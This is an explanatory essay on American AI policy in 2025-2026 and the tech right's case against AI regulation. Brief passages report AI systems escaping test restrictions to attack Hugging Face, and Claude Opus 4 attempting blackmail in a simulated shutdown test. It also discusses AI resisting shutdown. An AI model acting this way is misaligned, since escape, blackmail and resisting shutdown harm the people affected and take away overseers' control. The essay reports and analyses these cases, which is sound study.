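- Sacks and Kratsios had to draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws but leave alone those on child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI.

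Trump's main argument was that fifty sets of rules are hard to follow, particularly for startups. A supporter of strict AI safety rules could accept that argument and ask Congress for a single strict standard, but Trump asked for one that was "minimally burdensome".

Trump added an argument about diversity policy. Colorado had passed a law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unfair treatment by automated systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. Trump claimed that the law might force AI models to give false answers to avoid unequal results for protected groups. He asked the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces a federal ban on deceiving consumers, to explain when that ban would conflict with state laws that make models alter truthful answers. Under this theory, a state law on discrimination would require companies to deceive consumers. Even if courts accepted this theory,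 it would not affect laws that require companies to publish safety plans, so Trump also asked the commerce secretary to look for laws that violate companies' free speech by forcing them to disclose information.

The White House released its proposed framework for Congress in March 2026, with provisions on censorship, free speech and the protection of children.

### Anthropic becomes an opponent

The administration's quarrel with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, involved most of these disputes. In October 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of the systems he was helping to build. Sacks answered on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when a company gets the government to write rules that suit it. Within days Sacks also accused Anthropic of trying to bring in "woke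 AI" through Democratic states such as California, although Clark had written about the danger of losing control of AI, not diversity.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had praised much of the Action Plan, worked with the Pentagon and preferred a single federal standard to fifty state ones. Anthropic had supported a California law that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans but exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei argued that AI's effects on society should be a matter of policy, not politics.

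The exemption is good evidence that Anthropic was not using the California law to crush startups. But it does not settle the broader charge, because a company can sincerely fear its own technology and also benefit when customers and officials see it as the responsible choice.

Sacks made a similar accusation against a much larger group, a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organizations that he said a few very rich donors pay to spread fear of AI. Many groups that study or warn about catastrophic AI risk do depend on a small number of donors, above all the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. That is a good reason to check their work carefully, but it doesn't make the work wrong. In the terms of Kahan's model, Sacks gave his audience a reason to assign a report a likelihood ratio of 1, or treat it as no evidence either way, before reading it. The argument applies equally to investors who profit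 when AI companies grow.

The dispute with the Pentagon, which began in early 2026, was instead about how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and called the company "radical left" and "woke". The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that bars defence contractors from using its technology, as Tom's Hardware explained in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. CPO Magazine attributed the blacklisting to Anthropic's refusal to allow Claude's use in autonomous weapons.

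Amodei said present models were not reliable enough for such weapons and that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. Anthropic sued to overturn the label, and the case was still unresolved in June 2026. The Pentagon also had a serious argument, since a military that depends on a supplier may not want that supplier to decide which operations are acceptable. A person can take either side without a view on whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe.

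Pentagon officials had also threatened to force Anthropic to cooperate by using the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence. Biden had used the same law to make companies report their safety tests. The tech right had treated that rule as government overreach, but the threat against Anthropic went much further.

### How a hacking model changed the policy

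In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Tom's Hardware reported that the model had identified thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic initially gave it to roughly 50 organizations, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026).

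The announcement alarmed federal officials and led the White House to support some safety measures, as Prairie Public reported in *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). In May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and Musk's xAI had agreed to security tests of their models, though the details later disappeared from its website.

Officials then spent weeks arguing over an executive order. An early draft would have made government review compulsory, and a later one would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days. Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May but postponed the signing that day because he worried the order would weaken America's position against China. CPO Magazine reported that technology executives had been calling to lobby against it. Mondaq described the final version as a compromise between the administration's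 national security and anti-regulation factions.

Trump signed that version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order resembles Biden's in some respects. However, the two administrations asked companies for different things.

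| | Biden's reporting rule (2023) | Trump's testing framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Must companies take part? | Yes | No |
| Which models? | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if trained mainly on biological data | Those whose hacking ability passes a threshold set by the National Security Agency using classified tests |
| What does the government get? | Information about training and security, and the results of the company's own tests | Access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it |
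| Which dangers? | Biological weapons, hacking, manipulation of events and self-copying | Hacking |

Trump's framework is weaker than Biden's because a company can decline to take part, and narrower because it covers only one kind of harm. But a company that takes part gives the government more than it would have under Biden, because officials can examine the model itself instead of relying on the company's report. They also help choose which outside organizations get early access. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, told The Register that such powers could let an administration punish companies it is in conflict with.

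OpenAI's Sam Altman said the order "gets the balance right", and Google and Anthropic also welcomed it. The White House finished the framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check what companies had agreed to.

Trump stated in the order that nothing in its section on testing authorized compulsory licensing or approval of new models. That sentence did not limit the government's powers under other laws. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government used one of those powers to order Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic chose to disable both models for everyone.

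The directive was the first known use of American export controls to restrict a specific advanced AI model, according to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic said officials believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the officials had shown it only minor, already known problems, and that other public models could do the same things without a workaround. Aydoğan Ağlarcı's *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (2026) quotes the company's warning that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

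A general worry about hacking explains the government's decisions about Anthropic and OpenAI better than retaliation against Anthropic does. In the same month as the letter to Anthropic, the White House asked OpenAI, with which it had no comparable quarrel, to delay a model, and that request led Sacks to protest. It is still natural to suspect retaliation given Anthropic's history with the administration, and the suspicion was harder to dismiss because the letter did not explain the government's concern in detail.

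The events of spring 2026 are the clearest case of the administration changing course because of evidence. Trump had come to office promising to remove controls on AI, but his officials restricted particular models after seeing what such models could do. They did not need to trust Anthropic's motives, because governments and banks could look at the flaws Mythos had found. Officials acted on hacking, where the evidence was concrete and the remedy fitted existing ideas about national security, but they did not adopt comparable measures against job losses or the danger of AI systems escaping human control.

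### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The risk of losing control of AI became harder to ignore after July 2026, when OpenAI's systems broke out of their restrictions during a test and attacked Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. By autumn, voters were increasingly pressing members of Congress to slow AI development, according to AFP.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, so its value depends on whether the auditors get real access and publish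 what they find. The administration included Anthropic even though it had called the company "woke" a few months earlier.

The same day, Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications wherever the law allows, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. Trump uses the term for today's AI in general, but researchers normally use it for AI that far exceeds human ability, which is what many of those who fear human extinction have in mind.

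On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, a former Wall Street lawyer and financial regulator with no background in the technology industry. The other leaders include Scott Kupor, formerly of Andreessen Horowitz, and Emil Michael, a former Uber executive who handled the dispute with Anthropic for the Pentagon. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also names Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as leaders.

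The force has no power to regulate companies. Its members have 120 days, until about early February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do. They will also review how the government learns about breaches, hacks and other incidents and suggest ways to improve its response under existing law, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Trump told the force to work with consumers and religious organizations as well as AI companies, according to the Financial Express's *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). Choosing an intelligence chief moved the top AI job from an investor to a national security official, but investors and their former colleagues stayed close to it.

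### The argument for being first

The administration itself defends light regulation mainly by pointing to China. It argues that if American companies slow down, Chinese companies will take the lead and China's government will gain military and economic power. Clayton presented this as a safety argument. "The risk of not being first is high," he told The Wall Street Journal, because the country that leads will be better able to deal with the dangers.

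Trump also argues that the police and courts can deal with people who misuse AI. In his June order, he told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. The threat of prison may well deter human hackers, but it is less clear whom a prosecutor should charge when an AI system attacks a computer network without a person telling it to.

The argument about China is strongest for harms that depend on who has the technology. An American lead in cyber defence would help against Chinese attackers, and a rule that delayed American defenders for months could do damage. The argument is weaker for loss of control, because a system that its developers cannot control is dangerous whichever country builds it. Being first reduces that danger only if the leader uses its advantage to be careful, which a race discourages.

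The administration did not always put slowing China ahead of business either. Reuters noted that Sacks, while AI czar, oversaw a loosening of Biden's limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. Supporters answered that selling the chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while a ban would push China to build its own. That may be right, but the chips also help Chinese companies catch up, and many Republicans who want to win the race opposed the sales.

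## Does dismissing AI risk follow from free-market or conservative beliefs?

A person who believes in free markets has reasons to oppose many AI rules, and a conservative may distrust the officials who would enforce them. But neither belief settles how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. It is easy to miss this because supporters of the package usually make four claims together:

- Severe harm from AI is unlikely.
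- Rules on AI would cost more than they save.
- Large companies would capture the rules, or officials would use them to censor.
- If America holds back, China will take the lead.

Only the claim that severe harm is unlikely is an estimate of the danger. The claim about cost depends partly on that estimate, because a rule cannot save much if there is little danger, but it also depends on how well the rule works. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and has a 10% chance of happening, and that a licensing law would cost $50 billion. If the law cuts the chance to 9%, it saves $100 billion on average, which is more than it costs. If it cuts the chance only to 9.9%, it saves $10 billion, which is less than it costs. Two people who agree that the danger is 10% can therefore disagree about the law.

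In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) divided supporters of AI rules into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", after two groups that wanted America to ban alcohol in the 1920s. The Baptists sincerely thought alcohol was destroying society, while the bootleggers made money selling it illegally. He argued that the bootleggers usually get the rules they want, even when the Baptists are right about the danger. If so, the fact that some companies would profit from AI rules is no evidence that AI is safe.

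### Would a machine turn on people?

In the essay, which he published through his firm, also known as a16z, Andreessen mainly argued that fear of killer AI rests on a category error. Animals fight to survive because they evolved to, he wrote, but AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He said it has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also complained that the people who fear AI offer no testable hypothesis, and compared them to an apocalyptic cult.

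A thing does not have to be alive to pursue a goal. The investment firm Point Nine objected to Andreessen's inference from "not alive" to "no goals" in *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*. A chess program has no desires in the human sense, yet it reliably stops its opponent from winning. An AI system trained to complete tasks might resist a shutdown in the same way, because it can't complete them once it is off. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, noticed that Andreessen promised "infinitely compassionate" AI tutors a few pages before insisting that AI wants nothing. If training can produce something that works like compassion, it might also produce something that works like malice.

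Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis was reasonable, and researchers have since tested parts of the idea. In an extreme simulated shutdown test, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs. *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026) cites this result to accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy, but the result is also evidence that a model can act as if it had goals of its own. The test was artificial, so it does not show how often a model would do this in ordinary use. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is harder to dismiss because the target was a real company. Neither case comes close to showing that AI could kill everyone.

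Andreessen also rejected the fear of mass unemployment. He argued that new technology lowers prices, which leaves people with money to spend on other things and creates new jobs. This process has worked well in the past, but it depends on people still being able to do some work better or more cheaply than machines. If AI could replace all human labour, he expected prices to fall almost to zero and everyone to live in plenty. But low prices would still do little for people without wages, savings or a share in the machines.

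Andreessen did accept one kind of severe harm, writing that there was "no question" AI would make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do bad things. His overall view seems to have changed little since. In *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), two months before the Hugging Face attack, he still expected AI's long-term effects to be overwhelmingly positive.

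Sacks has been less dismissive. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him as saying in May 2025 that loss of control and widespread job losses were "legitimate things to worry about", though he thought people were exaggerating them far beyond the evidence. In a more recent clip, he says his biggest worry is that a company will train a superintelligence to see itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions. This is also a worry about losing control of AI, and he blames Anthropic for it.

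### What would rules cost?

In August 2026 Sacks predicted that a federal agency for testing models would become a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He said drug and aircraft regulators take years to approve products, and that AI companies would wait in line while China moved ahead.

Even people who think the danger is serious can see harm in delay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He still called for slower progress because he thought safety work was falling behind.

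Andreessen's alternative was to enforce existing criminal law, as Trump later proposed, and to use AI for defence. Sacks prefers product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause. Both approaches fit free-market principles and require no new agency.

But courts mostly act after the harm, and a company cannot pay more than it has. Once the possible damages exceed that amount, a disaster ten times worse would cost the company nothing extra. Liability may therefore be a good remedy for ordinary cyberattacks but a poor one for mass deaths. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a deal an externality, and many who like markets accept externalities as a reason for government to step in, so a person can hold free-market beliefs and still want rules against catastrophic harm.

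### Who would write the rules?

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) makes a detailed conservative case that the largest companies would control any AI regulator. Its main precedent is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and approved no new major carriers in 40 years. The paper also argues that audits would cost a startup about as much as they would cost a large company, and that the experts advising a new agency would come from nonprofits that Anthropic's investors fund.

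Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* adds the example of meat inspection. The big Chicago meatpackers supported federal inspection and persuaded Congress to keep paying for it, while their smaller competitors struggled with the new requirements. But inspection also reopened European markets that had restricted American meat over sanitary concerns, which is why the packers wanted it in the first place.

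Exempting small companies, as California did, eases the burden on startups but does not stop a large company from influencing the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, complained that Amodei had written at length about controlling AI without saying anything about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

Sacks's own account of the industry weakens the argument about capture. In a post of 13 September 2026, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints, he said that Anthropic and OpenAI already had a duopoly on the most advanced AI. If he is right, two companies came to dominate the field with hardly any federal AI rules, so light regulation does not prevent concentration.

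In the same post, Sacks told the two companies to slow down on their own if their unreleased models frightened them. Anthropic partly did so. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. A company that slows down alone can lose ground to one that does not. An agreement among competitors would avoid this, but it might break antitrust law, which is why Amodei wanted the government to mediate.

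When Amodei proposed legislation on 30 November, Sacks again accused him of regulatory capture. This was consistent with what Sacks had said in September, that slowing down voluntarily would earn the companies goodwill but demanding their preferred rules in return would look like blackmail.

People outside the tech right distrust Anthropic too. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*, AI researcher Gary Marcus called Anthropic's talk of a slowdown rhetoric that required no sacrifice, made ahead of a share sale. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is more worried about AI than Amodei and calls even Anthropic's best safety practices "woefully inadequate". People can doubt the company's motives and hold almost any view of how dangerous AI is.

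### Would regulators censor AI?

Andreessen expected restrictions on AI to expand as they had on social media. He accepted that every platform has to restrict some content, but argued that once a system for removing content exists, officials and activists always demand that it remove more. He thought AI would matter even more than social media because it would become "the control layer for everything in the world".

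Sacks made a similar prediction in November 2026, after Democrats won control of Congress. In his scenario, described in Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a new federal department refuses to approve a model until the company addresses regulators' concerns about misinformation. This fear has some basis, since Google's parent company, Alphabet, called the Biden administration's pressure over online content "unacceptable and wrong" in September 2025.

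Republican officials could abuse the same power. In June 2026, Trump's Commerce Department forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Access returned about three weeks later, when Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. People who fear censorship therefore have good reason to limit what regulators may examine to risks such as hacking and biological weapons, and to give companies a right of appeal. Before the election, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would let the government block unsafe models but let companies challenge the decision in court.

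### China and world government

Andreessen called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all. He argued that China's government would use AI to control its own people and then spread that system abroad. Vance's Paris speech rested on a similar view of competition. On this view, even a perfectly safe American pause would be a disaster if it put China in charge.

Amodei estimates that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help with research on its successors. One 90-day wait could use up as much as half of a six-month lead.

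Amodei warns of catastrophe from AI and also sees China as a danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the size of the risks depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. He opposes a complete pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also wants stricter limits on selling advanced chips to China, which makes him tougher on China on this issue than many of his critics. Wilcox attacks his position on chips as self-interest.

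Lifland (2026) goes further in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, and that America's lead is too short for this without China's cooperation. He therefore thinks America should pause quickly to show that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have America resume development as slowly as it could without losing. The difficulty is that American officials would have to work out fairly early whether China was bargaining honestly.

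Other members of the tech right object to the international deal itself. Peter Thiel has warned that fear of catastrophe could lead people to accept a world government, which he sees as the greater danger. Andreessen, who shares this fear, argued that because AI is only "math and code", stopping it would require a world government that monitors every computer, and that such a government would leave no free society to protect.

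But the most advanced AI needs much more than code. Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic argue that chip factories and power grids may be what limits progress. Inspectors could check the largest data centres and leave ordinary computers alone. Such a treaty would do little about models that anyone can already download, which Townhall estimates are about four months behind the best closed ones. It would still be an agreement between governments, though one strict enough to last for decades might need more intrusive inspections than its supporters like to admit.

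Distrust of unaccountable power also applies to companies. *Trump 2.0 Runs on Tech Accelerationism* (Metcalf, 2025) quotes Thiel in 2010 praising technology as a way to "unilaterally change the world without having to constantly convince people". Someone who fears a world state because voters could not remove it has some reason to worry about companies with that power too.

### Which links are logical?

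Believing that AI poses little danger is a reason to oppose rules on it, but other objections to rules are not evidence that the danger is low. Rules could be bad, regulators corrupt and China ambitious even if AI were extremely dangerous.

The history of accelerationism also suggests that the political links came later. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes "effective accelerationism", an online movement that began in 2022 and that Andreessen joined. In an informal poll, its followers split about evenly between left and right. Its founders said they supported work on making AI behave as people intend, and objected mainly to letting fear guide the technology. Such a poll is weak evidence, but it fits what the 2017 survey of technology founders found about regulation and party.

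Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, thinks coalition politics explains whom the tech right attacks. Sacks attacks AI safety advocates more than populists, although the safety advocates are usually friendlier to technology. Leicht points out that the Republican Party has no AI safety senators, so attacking the movement carries no political risk for Sacks. If he treated worries about jobs or children's mental health with the same contempt, he would start a fight with powerful Republicans. Sacks's record mostly fits this explanation. He has mocked warnings about white-collar jobs, but he aimed the mockery at Anthropic.

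Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good and funds much work on AI safety. Wilcox, writing for conservative readers, calls it a "bizarre, left-wing ideology". This associates warnings about AI with the left, but it isn't evidence about whether the warnings are true.

Sacks responded differently to the government's two interventions in June 2026. He objected to its request that OpenAI delay a model but defended its order cutting off foreigners' access to Anthropic's models, saying "the ball is in Anthropic's court". The suspected flaw in Fable 5's safeguards made the Anthropic case different, but a general principle against government control of releases would have applied to both.

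### Conservative principles that point the other way

The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* divides the right into sceptics, techno-optimists such as Sacks and Andreessen, and a large pro-business group that includes most elected Republicans. The techno-optimists are the smallest group. Several long-standing conservative principles fit the sceptics' position at least as well as the techno-optimists'.

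Conservatives have often defended the right of states to make their own laws, but a federal ban on state AI laws would take away that right for AI. Sacks told Fox Business in December 2025 that he wanted to stop "blue states" from putting "woke ideology" into AI models. The ban would also bind Republican governors, including the sceptics Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah. A conservative can reply that AI products cross state lines and that the Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between states. That argument is respectable, but it puts a national market ahead of local control.

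The conflict over tradition is sharper. Many sceptics draw on Christian social thought, fear for families and small communities, and remember how quickly factory towns lost jobs to globalization. Andreessen wants to drive AI into the economy and society "as fast and hard as we possibly can". He compares this to Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, and conservatives have accepted rapid change before when they thought national survival required it. Without such an emergency, a preference for slow, tested change is a reason to be careful with AI.

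Distrust of concentrated power also divides the right. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser and a leading populist, uses the word "technofeudalism" for a future where wealthy technology interests control ordinary Americans. Sacks and Andreessen answer that they are defending startups against the tech giants. The American Conservative describes techno-optimists as habitually treating the interests of OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon as America's own, which is harder to reconcile with that answer.

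### People who mix the positions

Several prominent people accept some of the claims and reject others, which few would do if the claims depended on one another. Musk answered Amodei's September essay without endorsing any specific policy, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

| Person | Politics | Position on AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
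| Elon Musk | Backed Trump in 2024 | Answered Amodei's call to slow down with "Dario is right" while running an AI company himself | Outlook India |
| David Sacks | Former AI czar, still advises Trump | Supports voluntary slowing by the leading companies, opposes federal approval of models | Townhall |
| Steve Bannon | Populist supporter of Trump | Fears that AI will give wealthy technology interests control over ordinary people | The American Conservative |
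| Josh Hawley | Republican senator from Missouri | Has made opposition to AI central to his politics and proposed safety measures with a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal | Leicht |
| Dean Ball | Former Trump official, now at OpenAI | Excited about rapid progress, but proposed a deal that joins preemption to safety rules for the most advanced models | Leicht |
| Chris Lehane | Worked in Bill Clinton's White House, now at OpenAI | Called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026 and endorsed four California bills | Malone News |

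These examples show that the combinations are possible, but not that they are common. Ball and Lehane may be expressing their employer's interests as well as their own beliefs.

### The package on the left

Some people on the left combine worry about AI with hostility towards billionaires, environmental objections and opposition to Trump. Metcalf does this in a single essay, arguing that technology "oligarchs" are using Trump to build an undemocratic future and consuming public resources and the natural environment in the process. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who won a Senate seat in Michigan in November 2026, campaigned for a federal agency that could inspect AI laboratories, block releases and order a shutdown. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence.

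People can also hold one of these positions without the others. Knowing whether data centres use too much electricity does not help anyone judge whether AI could escape human control. A person can think that billionaires are too powerful and still think that AI is an overpriced chatbot.

Hostility to billionaires has a closer logical connection to some AI risks. A few owners who control a very powerful technology could abuse it even if it obeyed them perfectly. But that danger may call for a different remedy from loss of control. Spreading advanced AI among many owners would weaken the billionaires but also create more places where someone could lose control of a system.

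Metcalf attacks motives much as Sacks does. He claims that the technology leaders around Trump seem to want AI to rule or replace humanity, and he relies heavily on the writers Nick Land and Curtis Yarvin as evidence. He includes Andreessen among them, although Andreessen wrote that people would own and control AI. Metcalf has a better case when he asks who would hold these leaders' companies to account, but he offers almost no evidence about whether AI systems could escape control.

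People can also oppose Trump without supporting strict AI rules. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, accuses Trump and congressional Republicans of letting the AI industry "run wild". He and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, wrote the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the homeland security secretary order companies to shut down AI products.

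## Why do many conservatives reject the package?

Many of the conservatives who reject the package are loyal supporters of Trump. They part with the tech right over how dangerous AI is, over whether it needs rules, or over both. The three camps that The American Conservative described in August 2026 differ on both questions:

| Camp | Examples | View of the dangers | View of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
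| Sceptics | Josh Hawley, Ron DeSantis, Spencer Cox | Rapid AI development threatens jobs, children, families and local communities, and gives a tiny elite too much power | Limit children's access to chatbots and restrict data centres |
| Techno-optimists | David Sacks, Marc Andreessen | AI will improve nearly everyone's life, and the main danger is losing to China | As few as possible, with a federal ban on state AI laws |
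| Pro-business middle | Ted Cruz and most elected Republicans | Some concern about ill effects, but many have thought little about AI | Usually against, with some cheap concessions |

On data centres, for example, members of the middle camp propose that developers pay extra for electricity and say communities should control development, but they don't support the sceptics' stricter bills. The magazine considers this camp the easiest to persuade. Politicians without firm views have little reason to resist a party cue or pressure from their voters.

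Both sceptics and techno-optimists are internally divided on some issues, such as whether the government should own shares in AI companies.

### What the sceptics fear

Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, warned that AI would cause mass unemployment among working-class Americans, Mint reported in late 2025. Steve Bannon has given similar warnings on his podcast, "War Room". Trump's team replies that AI will create many new jobs, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*. This is a disagreement about a forecast, so employment figures could eventually settle it. The sceptics are vaguer about remedies. The American Conservative suggests that protecting workers from new technology raises awkward questions for Republicans.

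The sceptics point to harms that parents say AI has already done to children. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and a former teacher and school counsellor, helped pass a state ban on using AI to make sexually explicit material featuring children. In an interview for Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, she said she wanted Texas to keep regulation light but not to "beta-test on our kids".

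Hawley's main objection is partly religious. At a conference of nationalist conservatives in September 2025, he attacked "transhumanism", the idea that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, as incompatible with "Americanism". Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, told Woolf that people who try to build something greater than the human mind are making "a de facto God", and called the project blasphemous. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, traced this objection to the evangelical belief that God made humans in his image and nothing should supersede them.

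Someone who thinks it is wrong to build an imitation of God would object even if the machine never hurt anybody. Other Christians are less hostile. A group of ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 wanted the AI revolution to accelerate, but "responsibly".

The sceptics also distrust AI companies. Bannon has called the heads of the leading AI firms "the four horsemen of the apocalypse" and warned that their technology would reduce ordinary Americans to "digital serfs". Wes Hodges of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, told Mint that conservatives had lost trust in technology companies over several decades. Andreessen sees the fights over online speech as a reason to keep officials away from AI. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee draws the opposite lesson, and has accused the companies of exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives".

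Residents can oppose a local data centre without predicting what AI will do, because they can see the buildings and worry about their electricity bills. Amy Kremer, who founded Women for Trump, now chairs Humans First, a conservative group that is organizing a national bus tour against data centres. In September 2026 she spoke in Berkeley County, West Virginia, a solidly Republican area where a developer plans a $4 billion data centre. She told the crowd she wanted conservatives "to know it's okay to stand up", according to The Irish Times' *Maga base exasperated as Trump embraces AI*. In effect, this gave Republicans a party cue that competed with the president's.

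Some sceptics also fear that humans will lose control of AI. Bannon has called AI "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind", according to The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret*. He wants to slow or stop it and put it under human control, and has joined the socialist senator Bernie Sanders in demanding a pause. Few other conservative politicians make this their main concern. People who oppose data centres or children's chatbots may agree with Bannon about regulation but not about the most extreme dangers.

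### The fight over state AI laws

The sceptics won their biggest victory in the summer of 2025, when they helped remove a ban on state AI laws from Trump's main tax and spending bill. The ban began in the House, where the Energy and Commerce Committee passed a clause on 13 May that would have stopped states from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decisions for ten years, according to Maria Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee.

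The drafters then softened the clause by exempting state laws that impose criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The House passed the whole bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, so Greene's vote alone could have defeated it. She voted for it, but on 3 June she wrote that she hadn't known about the AI clause and would have voted against the bill if she had, according to PolitiFact.

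Senate Republicans were using a budget procedure that let them pass the bill without any Democratic votes but excluded provisions that were not mainly about the budget. Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. Under his text of 5 June, states that wanted new federal broadband money would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws for ten years. On 22 June the parliamentarian, who interprets the Senate's rules, decided that this version could stay in the bill, according to ML Strategies (2025).

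Cruz also said that under his revised plan, states with AI laws would lose access only to a new $500 million fund, not to the existing $42 billion broadband programme. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* reports that Cantwell's office disputed this and said the new wording still threatened the larger programme.

The right was divided. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* publicized praise for the ban from conservative groups and technology entrepreneurs. The Texas Tribune (2025) named Blackburn, Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the ban's most determined Republican opponents. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Trump's former press secretary, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, also asked Congress to drop the ban. They praised Trump's vision of American "AI dominance" but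 refused to give up their states' powers to protect citizens.

On the last weekend of June, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a compromise that cut the ban to five years and exempted certain laws, including those on children's online safety and the use of a person's voice or likeness. Blackburn cared about the last exemption because Tennessee's ELVIS Act restricts AI imitations of musicians' voices. But the text, published on GovInfo, protected such laws only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". An AI company could have argued in court that a child safety law burdened it too much.

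Woolf reports that Bannon and others angrily contacted Blackburn's office. Blackburn withdrew from the deal less than 24 hours after making it, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. She then joined Cantwell in proposing an amendment to remove the whole clause.

At 4:04 a.m. on 1 July, Cruz told the Senate that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" and that it would have passed easily. He withdrew it, said many colleagues would prefer not to vote on the matter, and suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would not have recorded how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote, and at 4:24 a.m. the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

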